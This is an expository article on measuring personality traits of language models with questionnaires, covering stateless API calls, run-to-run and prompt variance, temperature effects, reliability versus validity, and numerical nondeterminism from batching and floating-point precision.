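# Repeated runs and stateless queries in measuring the traits of language models

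## What a trait profile, a run and a stateless call are

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), the serving software picks one, and the two steps repeat until the answer is complete. Psychologists and computer scientists now give these models questionnaires designed to measure people's personality, moral values and social attitudes, and publish the scores as a description of the model. Researchers can check such a description by giving the questionnaire again. Sometimes they get the same scores nearly every time, and sometimes the scores vary widely. Some of this difference is due to the models, but a good part of it is due to what the researchers repeated and what they held fixed.

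Most of this work uses the Big Five, the standard division of human personality into openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) lists questionnaires that range from two questions per trait to 300 questions in all, including the BFI-2, which has twelve per trait. An *item* is one question or statement in a questionnaire. A *run* is one complete administration of the questionnaire to a model. A *profile* is the set of trait scores from one run or from the average of several.

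### Putting a questionnaire to a model

The model needs an instruction, the item and an answer scale, and researchers have a lot of freedom in choosing all three. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) prints its instruction for the 44-item Big Five Inventory. The instruction casts the model as a participant in a personality study, labels the five points of the scale from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly", asks for one integer per item in a machine-readable format, and forbids any mention of being an AI. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) instead tell the model how to apply the items to itself as an AI. Their program sends each item in a separate request, with the answer options and a 32-token limit on the reply. Both studies can report an agreeableness score, but the scores come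 from rather different prompts.

A researcher can also score an item without having the model write an answer. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) compared the probabilities that the model assigned to each scale option as the next piece of text, and took the most probable option as the response. This method involves no random draw, so they produced variation by changing the biographical description and the phrasing around each item, in 1,250 combinations. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), a software framework for questionnaire experiments, also supports letting the model write freely and classifying the text afterwards.

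Software then turns the reply into a number, and its rule for unusable replies can affect the score. *PsyAgent* (2026) assigns the neutral value 3 whenever its program finds no digit from 1 to 5, so a model that refuses an item in every run gets a 3 every time. Shao and colleagues resubmit the item up to four more times, keep the first usable answer, and leave the item out of the average if there is none. This avoids the invented 3s, but an item that the model refuses four times and then answers once still counts as answered.

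Many questionnaires include reverse-scored items, statements that point away from the trait. On a scale from 1 to 5 the scorer replaces the answer with 6 minus the answer. Suppose a model gives these invented answers to four extraversion items:

| Statement | Answer | Scoring | Item score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am the life of the party. | 4 | as given | 4 |
| I feel comfortable around people. | 4 | as given | 4 |
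| I don't talk a lot. | 2 | 6 − 2 | 4 |
| I keep in the background. | 3 | 6 − 3 | 3 |

The trait score is the average, 15/4 = 3.75. If the model answers 2 instead of 3 to the last statement in the next run, the score rises to 4.00. The Big Five Inventory works the same way with more items, as *Humanizing LLMs* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes. One step on one item moves a two-item score by 0.5, a four-item score by 0.25 and a twelve-item score by about 0.08, so the same unsteadiness in the answers looks much worse on a short questionnaire than on a long one.

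Reverse-scored items are meant to catch respondents who agree with everything. A model that always answers 4 to all four statements scores (4 + 4 + 2 + 2)/4 = 3.00 on every run, which on its own would look like a steady, middling personality. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of language-model research in psychology, cites work by Sühr and colleagues in which models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts.

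### Stateless calls

Researchers usually reach a commercial model through its API (application programming interface), which lets their program send requests to the provider's servers and get text back. In a *stateless call*, the model receives only what that request contains. Answering an item does not change the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so the next request uses the same weights and whatever text the researcher includes. OpenAI's current guide to conversation state describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes requests to its Claude models as stateless by default.

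In a conversation built on such a service, the program resends the whole transcript with each new question. To ask a tenth question, it sends the first nine questions, their answers and the new question, and the model works from that text. Anthropic notes that developers can write the assistant's previous turns themselves. A tester could therefore insert nine invented answers of "strongly agree" before the tenth item, and the model would have no separate record that contradicted them.

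A stateless call carries nothing over from earlier requests, but earlier answers within a reply can still affect later ones. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* asks for answers to 44 items in a single reply. Even if that request is stateless, the model produces its thirtieth answer with its first twenty-nine already in the text. Shao and colleagues send each item in a separate request with no history, which also prevents this.

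Some API features make calls stateful. OpenAI's Conversations API stores the exchange on its servers, and its `previous_response_id` parameter chains a new request to an earlier response. Anthropic's message threads, in beta, keep a conversation until five minutes after its last request. With any of these, the researcher's program sends only the new item, but the model still receives the old ones. When requests are chained, OpenAI bills the earlier tokens as input each time, which is consistent with the server resending the transcript. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, but a saved response can affect a later answer only if the later request draws on it.

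Chat products have other drawbacks for testing. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) advises against them because they may add memory from earlier sessions or the user's custom instructions, and because they typically do not let the tester fix the model version or sampling settings. The company that runs the product also puts a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's message, often where the user cannot see it. Two people who type the same item into the same chat product may therefore send quite different requests to the model. Over the API, the tester writes the request and can archive it.

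Repeated runs can still mislead if software between the tester and the model saves replies and reuses them for identical requests. A hundred runs will then agree perfectly because the model answered only once. Lin knows of no such reply cache at OpenAI or Anthropic but warns that research pipelines can contain one. The caching that providers do offer poses no problem, because it stores the processed input and still generates a new reply. If a tester cannot switch off a reply cache, Lin suggests putting a unique identifier in each prompt. This works, but it makes the requests slightly different from one another.

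### Five sources of differing scores

If two runs give extraversion scores of 3.75 and 4.25, at least five things could have caused the difference. Repeating an identical request reveals only some of them.

| Source | What differs | Does repeating an identical request reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The random draw from the model's probabilities | Yes, at any temperature above 0 |
| Numerical differences on the server | Rounding in the computation, which can shift the probabilities slightly | Yes, but only repeats at temperature 0 separate it from sampling |
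| Item order and wording | The text of the request | No. The tester has to change the order or the wording |
| Earlier answers in the context | The turns or answers that precede the item | No, if the request holds the same earlier turns each time. The tester has to compare different histories, or a history with none |
| Change of the model over time | The weights, or the system that serves them | Not within one sitting. The tester has to repeat the request on later dates |

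*Temperature* is the setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the software draws a token. At 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so repeats should be identical, but rounding differences can still change the answer. These differences can arise when a server lacks *batch invariance*, that is, when the result for one request depends on how many others the server processes alongside it. Lin describes near-perfect consistency at temperature 0 in the review, but is rightly more cautious in the workflow paper.

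Sampling and server arithmetic together produce the *run-to-run variance*, the variance of a score when the model, prompts and settings stay the same. *Prompt variance* comes from changing the order, wording or format of the items while keeping their meaning, and it can be much larger. Kreutner and colleagues report that the small model Llama-3.1-8B chose the same answer option more than twenty times as often when it was last in the list as when it was first. Repeating the request with the options in a fixed order would not reveal this effect.

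The fourth source depends on what the researcher repeats. Resending an identical request with a fixed history holds the earlier answers constant. If the researcher instead reruns the questionnaire as a live conversation, a chance difference at item 3 becomes part of the input for item 4 and every later item. Run-to-run variance then includes the effects of earlier answers on later ones, and the researcher cannot tell from the scores alone how much of the variance comes from those effects.

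*Drift* is a change in answers between dates that comes from the model or its serving system. It is easily confused with other sources of variation. Shao and colleagues collected answers under one prompt in April 2026 and under a reworded prompt in June. They acknowledge that the differences may reflect changes in the deployed models as well as the new wording. Interleaving the two prompts on the same days would have separated these effects.

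### Standard deviation and standard error

Take five runs with extraversion scores of 3.75, 4.00, 3.75, 3.50 and 3.75. Their mean is 3.75. The *standard deviation* measures how far single runs typically fall from that mean:

s = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ]

Here xᵢ is the score of one run, x̄ is the mean and n is the number of runs. The squared distances add up to 0.125. Dividing by 4 gives a variance of 0.031, and the square root is about 0.18.

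The *standard error* measures how uncertain the mean is. For independent runs it is s/√n, here 0.18/√5, or about 0.08. With twenty runs and the same spread it would be 0.04. More runs shrink the standard error toward zero, while the standard deviation approaches a fixed value that depends on the model and the test conditions. If a paper reports "3.75 ± 0.04" without saying which of the two 0.04 is, readers can't tell whether the model's scores vary little between runs or vary a lot but were averaged over many runs.

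The standard error also reflects only what varied between the runs. If every run used the same wording on the same afternoon, 0.04 is the uncertainty about the mean for that wording on that afternoon. A common mistake, according to Lin's review, is to treat 1,000 completions from one model as 1,000 independent participants, which makes the confidence intervals far too narrow for any broader claim.

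### Reliability, validity and stable traits

*Reliability* is the consistency of a measurement. *Validity* is whether the score means what the researcher takes it to mean. Lin illustrates both with thermometers. If a thermometer's readings for one healthy person jump between about 95°F and 103°F, it is unreliable and can't be used to diagnose a fever. A clinical thermometer in boiling water gives its maximum reading every time, but that reading provides almost no information about the water. Similarly, the model that agrees with every item always scores 3.00, so its score is reliable but not valid.

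Psychologists distinguish several forms of reliability. Test-retest reliability is agreement between two administrations of the same questionnaire, parallel-forms reliability is agreement between differently worded versions, and internal consistency is agreement among the items for one trait. A score cannot correlate with anything else more strongly than the square root of its reliability, so low reliability limits the validity a study can demonstrate. At a reliability of 0.40, the highest possible correlation is about 0.63. High reliability does not guarantee validity, because runs can agree fully when they all share the same bias.

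Serapio-García and colleagues define personality as a characteristic pattern of thought, feeling and behaviour. A human trait is stable when people keep roughly the same positions relative to one another over time. The BFI-2 has test-retest reliabilities of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks, according to figures Lin's review takes from Soto and John. These coefficients compare many people, so one person's answers can change a little without affecting them much. Running one model a hundred times gives a standard deviation but no coefficient of this kind. To get one, a researcher needs several models or several items to compare. Measures such as the intraclass correlation (ICC) then give the share of the variance that comes from real differences between them.

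Over the eight weeks between tests, a person's mood changes, things happen to them, and their memory of their first answers fades, whereas nothing happens to a model between two stateless calls a minute apart. Lin therefore treats retesting a stateless model as a measure of its response variance, the randomness in its output for a given input, rather than a test of whether a trait lasts. A hundred identical profiles collected in an hour are much weaker evidence of a lasting trait than one good retest of a human sample.

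To deserve the comparison, a claim about a model would have to be that its scores keep their position relative to other models' scores when the wording, item order, preceding context and date all change, and that the same tendency appears in the model's behavior outside the questionnaire. The claim would also have to specify whether the trait belongs to the weights alone or to the weights together with a particular system prompt. Lin's review reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo's Big Five scores stayed stable over about four months and two versions, but that prompts assigning it a character could shift them. Whether those shifts count against stability depends on which of the two the claim is about.

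Researchers who see the gap tend to use weaker terms. Serapio-García and colleagues write of "synthetic" personality, and Shao and colleagues of "response signatures". Lin's workflow paper goes further and proposes naming the score after the behaviour it records, such as a response-organization tendency, and using "conscientiousness" only when someone has shown that the measurement is equivalent in models and in people.

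## One hundred runs on four models, and the effect of temperature

The most direct way to find out how much a model's scores vary is to give it the same questionnaire many times. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, did this 100 times with each of two small models, ChatGLM3-6B and Llama3.1-8B, and two large ones, GPT-4o and DeepSeek. The study lists the last as "DeepSeek-V3/R1", which combines the names of two different models. Each run included the 60-item Chinese BFI-2 and three reworded versions of it, along with a 93-item Chinese version of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) and two reworded versions of that. The MBTI sorts people into 16 types by four either-or dimensions. The prompt told the model to reply with only the option number, and every run started without memory of the others.

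The team also fixed the random seed, the number that starts the software's random draws. With the same seed for every run, at least the small models should have given the same answers all 100 times. Their answers varied, so the seed probably changed between runs or applied only to the start of the series. The description of the procedure also omits the temperature, which alone can change such variances severalfold.

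A BFI-2 trait score here is the sum of twelve answers, so it ranges from 12 to 60 with a midpoint of 36. The table gives each model's mean over 100 runs on the original wording, with the run-to-run variance in brackets.

| Model | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | 37.9 (5.1) | 38.3 (8.7) | 38.6 (5.1) | 33.9 (7.7) | 39.5 (5.3) |
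| Llama3.1-8B | 35.7 (10.6) | 40.7 (9.3) | 35.5 (8.9) | 34.5 (11.9) | 42.1 (8.4) |
| DeepSeek | 46.4 (5.9) | 57.9 (1.7) | 56.4 (2.8) | 18.4 (3.2) | 51.5 (3.8) |
| GPT-4o | 40.3 (5.1) | 57.1 (2.2) | 55.1 (1.4) | 18.4 (2.3) | 50.2 (3.6) |

The largest variance, 11.9 for Llama3.1-8B's neuroticism, is a standard deviation of 3.4 points on the sum, or 0.29 on the 1-to-5 scale. Individual answers vary more than their average because changes in the twelve answers partly cancel out. If the items vary independently, each has a variance of about 1, so a typical answer moves by about one step between runs. A program that picked answers from 1 to 5 at random would have a variance of 2 per item and 24 per trait. Llama3.1-8B's trait variances are between a third and a half of the latter.

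Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more stable. GPT-4o and DeepSeek do have much lower variances on agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism, but their average answers on those traits are close to an end of the scale, which limits how much scores can vary. On extraversion, where GPT-4o scores nearer the middle, its variance is the same as ChatGLM3-6B's, and DeepSeek's is slightly higher. On the original MBTI, ChatGLM3-6B has the lowest average variance of the four. Llama3.1-8B is clearly the most variable on the BFI-2, but two small models and two large ones are too few to establish an effect of size.

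The study reports that a model can be stable on one trait and unstable on another. It also reports that the models' overall stability differs from that of people, with BFI-2 variances ranging from 0.97 to 14.62 across models and wordings. The models also varied in ways that the human participants did not. ChatGLM3-6B often refused items in two of the reworded versions, and Llama3.1-8B sometimes chose option C on the MBTI, which offers only A and B.

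Rewording also changed the average scores. Llama3.1-8B's conscientiousness rose from 35.5 to 45.8 when the items became fill-in-the-blank sentences with options from "never" to "always". This increase is more than three times the standard deviation between runs of the original items.

Wang and colleagues propose defining a model's personality as the distribution of its scores over many runs, with a mean and a variance. This is a sensible way to report the results. Their claim that the distribution is normal (bell-shaped) has weaker support. They drew the curve by entering the mean and standard deviation into a spreadsheet's normal-distribution function, which produces a bell curve however the scores are actually distributed.

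### Variance across runs and correlation across people

For comparison, the team gave the same questionnaires twice, two weeks apart, to 60 people aged 18 to 30. The correlations between the two sittings ranged from 0.716 to 0.931 across all versions. On the original BFI-2, they ranged from 0.764 for agreeableness to 0.903 for neuroticism. Wang and colleagues conclude that people are far more stable than the models and that an individual participant's variance was close to zero.

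The conclusion doesn't follow from these figures. A retest correlation compares people with one another, and under the usual assumptions it is roughly

r = between-person variance / (between-person variance + within-person variance)

The variance over 100 runs of one model corresponds only to the within-person variance, which is (1 − r) times the total.

Suppose the standard deviation across people is 8 points on the 12-to-60 scale, an invented but plausible figure, for a total variance of 64. The retest correlation for extraversion was 0.889, which gives a within-person variance of 0.111 × 64 = 7.1, compared with variances of 5.1 for GPT-4o and 5.9 for DeepSeek. For agreeableness, the correlation was 0.764, which gives a within-person variance of 15.1, higher than the variance for any of the four models. On this assumption, people's scores varied more than the large models' scores, although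 the people's tests were two weeks apart and the models had no such interval.

We can also treat the four models as four respondents. Their mean extraversion scores have a variance of about 21.2, and the average variance between runs is 6.6. The expected correlation between two runs is then 21.2/(21.2 + 6.6), or about 0.76, which is lower than the human 0.889. For agreeableness, the same calculation gives about 0.95, which is higher than the human 0.764. Four models are far too few for a reliable coefficient, but the calculation shows that the data don't support a general ranking of people above models.

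A similar mismatch can produce the opposite conclusion. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) finds that a model's scores vary less across 2,500 versions of the prompt than people's scores do in human norms. Those norms describe how much people differ from one another, so a lower variance in one model is expected and is not evidence that the model is steadier than a person.

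### How temperature changes an answer

The model gives each possible next token a raw score, z. The software divides the scores by the temperature T and turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If we know the probabilities at temperature 1, we can get the same result by raising each to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the resulting values. Temperatures below 1 concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, while temperatures above 1 spread it more evenly. At temperature 0 the formula divides by zero, so the software treats that setting as a special case.

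Suppose a model gives answer 3 on an item a probability of 0.05, answer 4 a probability of 0.80 and answer 5 a probability of 0.15. At temperature 0.5, each probability is raised to the power of 2, which gives 0.0025, 0.64 and 0.0225. Dividing each of these by their sum, 0.665, gives the second row below.

| Temperature | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
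| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.962 | 0.034 | 4.03 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 4.10 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.149 | 0.594 | 0.257 | 4.11 | 0.63 |

Raising the temperature increases the mean as well as the spread, because the model is more likely to answer 5 than 3, so its answers don't balance around 4. If 3 were more likely than 5, the mean would fall instead. A researcher who tests at temperature 0 and another who averages many runs at temperature 1 can therefore report different trait scores for the same model, and more runs will not remove the difference.

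Top-p sampling has a similar effect. The software keeps only the most probable tokens, stopping once their probabilities add up to at least p. If p is 0.9 in the example, answers 4 and 5 together reach 0.95, so the software drops answer 3. The mean rises to 4.16 and the standard deviation falls to 0.36.

The example treats the three answers as the only possible tokens, but a real vocabulary has over 100,000. Suppose that 100,000 other tokens equally share a total probability of 0.001 at temperature 1. At temperature 2, their total rises to about 87%, and most replies are no longer a number from 1 to 5. Results at high temperatures therefore depend heavily on top-p and on how the researcher's program handles unusable replies.

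### Why some runs are identical

The same arithmetic explains why some researchers get the same profile every time and others never do. Suppose a researcher sends each item of a 44-item questionnaire in a separate request, so that the draws are independent. If the most likely answer to every item has a probability of 0.999, a run matches the most likely set of answers with probability 0.999⁴⁴, or about 96%. If each probability is 0.80, a run matches with probability 0.80⁴⁴, or about 0.005% (roughly one run in 18,000).

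These could be the same model at different temperatures. If every item has the probabilities in the table, about 0.005% of runs match at temperature 1, about 19% at 0.5 and about 95% at 0.25. Trait scores match more often than full sets of answers because a higher answer to one item can cancel out a lower answer to another.

Identical answers across runs at temperature 1 are therefore evidence of sharply peaked probabilities for that prompt, but we can't infer from them why the probabilities are peaked. The model may have learned a general tendency, a habit of picking a particular option, or the wording of a well-known questionnaire.

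Identical runs can also come from the testing software. *LLMs Simulate Big Five Personality Traits* (2024) gives results for Llama2 at temperatures 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with five repeats each. Every score has a spread of ±0.00, yet the mean for openness falls from 3.04 to 3.00 to 2.92 under one version of the prompt. Peaked probabilities alone can't easily explain both facts. If the model gave its most likely answers in all five runs at temperature 1, it should have given the same answers at 0.3, and the mean should not have moved. A fixed seed, cached replies, or a small spread lost in rounding would explain the pattern better.

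Coarse scoring hides variation too. The MBTI reduces each dimension to a letter, so a score can move a long way without changing the letter. In the 100-run study, DeepSeek averaged 23.4 out of 27 on the sensing-intuition dimension, with a standard deviation of 1.6. If the letter changes at the halfway mark of 13.5, it would be the same in practically every run. ChatGLM3-6B averaged 10.9 out of 21 on extraversion-introversion, with a standard deviation of 1.7. With a halfway mark of 10.5 and a roughly bell-shaped spread, about four runs in ten would get the other letter. Judged by these letters, DeepSeek would look much more stable than ChatGLM3-6B, even though the standard deviations are almost the same.

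### Experiments that varied the temperature

In *Open Models, Closed Minds?*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2024) gave an MBTI-style test and the 44-item Big Five Inventory to 12 open models at temperatures 0.01 and 0.7. They asked the items one at a time in random order. Falcon got two personality types at the lower temperature and 12 at the higher one. The Llama models, Gemma and Phi3 got the type ENFJ (extraverted, intuitive, feeling, judging) at both.

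The Big Five scores of those steady models did change. Llama3-8B's neuroticism rose by 27%, though this is poor evidence against the types because the four letters don't cover neuroticism. Extraversion is a better example, since it fell by 10% in the larger Llama models while the E in their type didn't change. The direction of the changes also varied between models. Neuroticism rose by 35% in Vicuna and fell by 16% in Llama2-13B, so no single correction would convert scores from one temperature to another.

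In *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) gave the BFI-2 to six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. (The paper gives the step as 1, but 21 settings imply 0.1.) Across the six models together, as the temperature rose, neuroticism fell (correlation −0.59) and extraversion rose (correlation 0.50). Agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness had no significant trend. The answers were fairly steady up to a temperature of about 0.5 and unstable above it.

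Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou draw a parallel with studies that link creativity to high extraversion and low neuroticism in people, though they don't treat temperature as a psychological quantity. I think the parallel is unnecessary, because flattening the probabilities can move a mean up or down, depending on which of the less likely answers gain the most. The experiment also has only one answer per item at each temperature, so it can't separate the spread at a given setting from the difference between settings. They argue that the range of temperatures captures the randomness anyway. The range does help with the overall trend, but it doesn't show how much a model would vary at a single setting such as 0.7. Pooling six models can also hide differences between them, since opposite trends like those of Vicuna and Llama2-13B would partly cancel out.

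### Temperature 0 or the default setting

Researchers disagree about which temperature to use for a profile. The best argument for using 0 is that it removes the random draw, so any remaining variation must come from something else. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales* used 0 while changing the prompt 2,500 times, so nearly all of the differences can be attributed to the prompts. At a higher temperature, separating the effect of each version from chance would have required repeated runs of that version. Results at 0 are also easier to reproduce, although server arithmetic can still change some answers.

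The best argument for the default is that users normally receive sampled answers, so a profile at temperature 0 may describe behavior they rarely see. Lin argues in the review that the most reliable setting may be the least representative of ordinary use. Testing at 0 also discards most of the information in the probabilities. Suppose a model gives answer 2 a probability of 0.51 and answer 4 a probability of 0.49. At temperature 0 it always answers 2, and the item looks perfectly stable. Over many runs at temperature 1, the mean is 2.98.

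This also weakens the case for using temperature 0 to study wording. If a new wording changes those probabilities to 0.49 and 0.51, the answer at temperature 0 jumps by two points, although the probabilities have barely moved. If another wording lowers the probability of the top answer from 0.95 to 0.55, the answer at temperature 0 stays the same. So testing at temperature 0 exaggerates the effect of wording on items whose top answers are nearly tied and can miss large effects on other items.

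The provider or the application's developer chooses the default temperature, and different products may use different values. Two models tested at their defaults may therefore differ partly because of the settings, and Lin lists sampling settings among the confounds that can produce a false experimental effect. Using the same temperature for both models doesn't fully solve this, because the raw scores that the software divides by the temperature can be on different scales in different models.

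In my view the default temperature is the better choice for any claim about how a model answers its users, with enough runs to estimate both the mean and the spread. Temperature 0 is useful for checking a procedure and for a first look at wording effects. A researcher who can read the probabilities of the answer options doesn't need to sample at either temperature, because the formula gives the mean and standard deviation at every temperature. Serapio-García and colleagues had such probabilities but kept only the most probable option, which amounts to testing at temperature 0. The formula works only if the model answers straight away. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the temperature affects every token of the reasoning, and the researcher has to sample whole replies.

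### When the tester cannot choose the settings

Someone who runs an open model on their own hardware can set the temperature, top-p and seed. With a commercial API, the provider decides which of these settings a request can change, and this can differ between models from the same company. Testers should therefore check the documentation for the exact model on the date of the test, and record which settings they sent and whether the server accepted them.

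The tester can also check whether a setting that the server accepts has any effect. For temperature, the tester can send an item that gets varied answers 50 times at temperature 0 and 50 times at 1. If the two sets of answers are equally varied, the server is probably ignoring the setting. For a seed, the tester can compare repeats with the same seed against repeats with different seeds. When the aim is to measure variation, the seed should be left unset or changed with every run, because fixing a working seed repeats the same draws and makes the model look more stable than it is.

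If the provider fixes the temperature, the tester can still take repeated samples and report how often each answer came up. The result describes the model at the provider's setting, so the tester has to note in any comparison with another model that the settings may differ. If the provider's temperature is known to be 1, with no top-p cutoff, the tester can also estimate what would happen at lower temperatures. For example, if the model answers an item with 3 in 5 runs, 4 in 80 runs and 5 in 15 runs, out of 100, the estimated probabilities are those in the worked example, and the expected mean at a temperature of 0.5 is about 4.03. The estimate is rough for rare answers, and the method doesn't work for models that reason before they answer.

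## One thousand identical requests at temperature zero

The AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and got 80 different replies. With no random draw at temperature 0, the replies should all have been identical. The test, reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), used 1,000 tokens per reply with the reasoning mode off. The most common reply came back 78 times, so two replies picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

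All the replies agreed for the first 102 tokens, which gave Feynman's date of birth. At token 103, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both birthplaces are correct, and a reader would hardly notice the difference. Those 8 replies can account for at most 8 of the 80 different texts, so most of the variation arose later, among the other 992. After the company replaced some of the server's *kernels*, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the graphics processor (GPU), with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 replies were identical.

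### How other users' requests change the answer

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4 from left to right rounds 1004 to 1000, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1008 and rounds to 1010. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

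A language model's raw scores come from an enormous number of such sums. The server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the GPU divides the work among many cores. In a large batch, each core can do whole sums, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one sum across several cores and then add the partial totals. This changes the grouping and therefore the rounding. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, so their requests can change the last digits of the scores even though none of their text enters the reply.

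Such differences are usually harmless because the most probable token is well ahead, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* One run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The model ran in BF16, a 16-bit number format that is standard for this work and keeps only two or three significant digits.

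The size of BF16's rounding steps probably explains these figures. Under the temperature formula, a ratio of 49.75 to 43.91 corresponds to a difference of 0.125 between the two raw scores. Neighboring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are also 0.125 apart, so the two scores were probably one rounding step apart in the first run and equal in the second. Once the runs chose different words, the model was continuing two different texts, and nothing would make them converge.

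Thinking Machines Lab argues that the unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel threads finish doesn't fully explain why replies vary. Engineers often give this explanation, and the company quotes an example from Yuan and colleagues. When the company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. Thread order would change the sums if the cores added to a shared total as they finished, but the computation that produces a token typically has no such step. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would return the same replies, but the set keeps changing when many people use the server.

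If thread order were the cause, each repeat would vary independently, but if batch size is the cause, repeats sent under the same load can share the same rounding. A hundred repeats sent on a quiet night may therefore agree more closely than a hundred spread over a working day, and only the second set would show a tester how much users' answers vary.

### Precision, hardware and reasoning models

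In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025), Yuan and colleagues measured how much these differences affect test results. They ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 server configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Two of the models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The table gives standard deviations across the 12 configurations on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. FP32 is a 32-bit format with much smaller rounding errors.

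| Model | Reasons first? | Accuracy, BF16 (points) | Accuracy, FP32 (points) | Reply length, BF16 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | 9.15 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Yes | 4.60 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 1.71 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No | 1.92 | 0 | 119 |

The paper's abstract describes the largest figure as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which understates the variation. For 12 values to have a standard deviation of 9.15, the highest and lowest must be at least 17.5 points apart, which is a difference of at least six problems out of 30.

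The same model's scores varied far less on MATH500, a larger set of problems, with a standard deviation of 1.04 points in BF16, even though over 90% of its replies diverged at some point. Either most of the replies that diverged still reached the same answer, or the newly correct answers offset the newly wrong ones. In FP32 only 2.2% of replies diverged, but FP32 doubles the memory and running time. LayerCast, a compromise by Yuan and colleagues, stores the weights in BF16 and calculates in FP32. It kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32.

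Token probabilities also tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two, and more with small batches than with large ones. All four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for larger models.

Yuan and colleagues also tested at a temperature of 0.7, averaging 16 or 64 runs on AIME'24. They attribute most of the remaining differences between configurations to numerical precision. This is doubtful, because averages of random runs also differ by chance. If p is a model's chance of solving a problem, and p(1 − p) averages 0.1 across the 30 problems, sampling alone produces a standard deviation of √(0.1/(16 × 30)), or 1.4 points, for 16 runs. The reported standard deviations in BF16 range from 0.6 to 1.7 points. Three of the four models also varied in FP32.

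Rounding should matter less when the software samples. A slight shift in the probabilities, like a small change of wording, barely moves the average answer at temperature 1 but can flip a nearly tied answer at temperature 0. Rounding can therefore affect a single answer most at temperature 0, the setting researchers choose for reproducibility.

### The price and availability of identical replies

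Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, so they give up some of the optimizations that make small batches fast. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 replies with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Within weeks, SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, had its own deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% with the two faster of SGLang's three attention backends. In tests of 50 trials each, the normal mode produced up to 18 distinct outputs per test, while the deterministic mode always produced just one.

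Anyone who serves an open model can now turn this on. vLLM, another widely used serving program, also has the feature. Its documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still labels it as beta but lists support for Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware and dozens of tested models, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's open models. The feature in vLLM previously required Nvidia's H- or B-series GPUs. It is off by default in both programs.

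According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the program's deterministic mode uses a sampling seed of 42 unless the request gives another. Leaving the seed unset therefore no longer produces fresh draws, so anyone measuring variation has to send a different seed with each run.

Even with batch invariance, the same request can also get different replies on different types of GPU. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that GPU generations do the arithmetic differently. Their kernels fix the order of additions in the model's linear layers, which do most of the computation, and gave identical results for those layers on three GPU generations. The kernels run 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

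Cooper and colleagues also found a difference caused by the prompt rather than by arithmetic. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so the prompt changes if a test runs past midnight. In tests over two days, this produced differences of up to 37.6% between GPUs that would otherwise have agreed. A tester who archives only the questionnaire items, not the full prompt, could easily mistake this for server noise or a change in the model.

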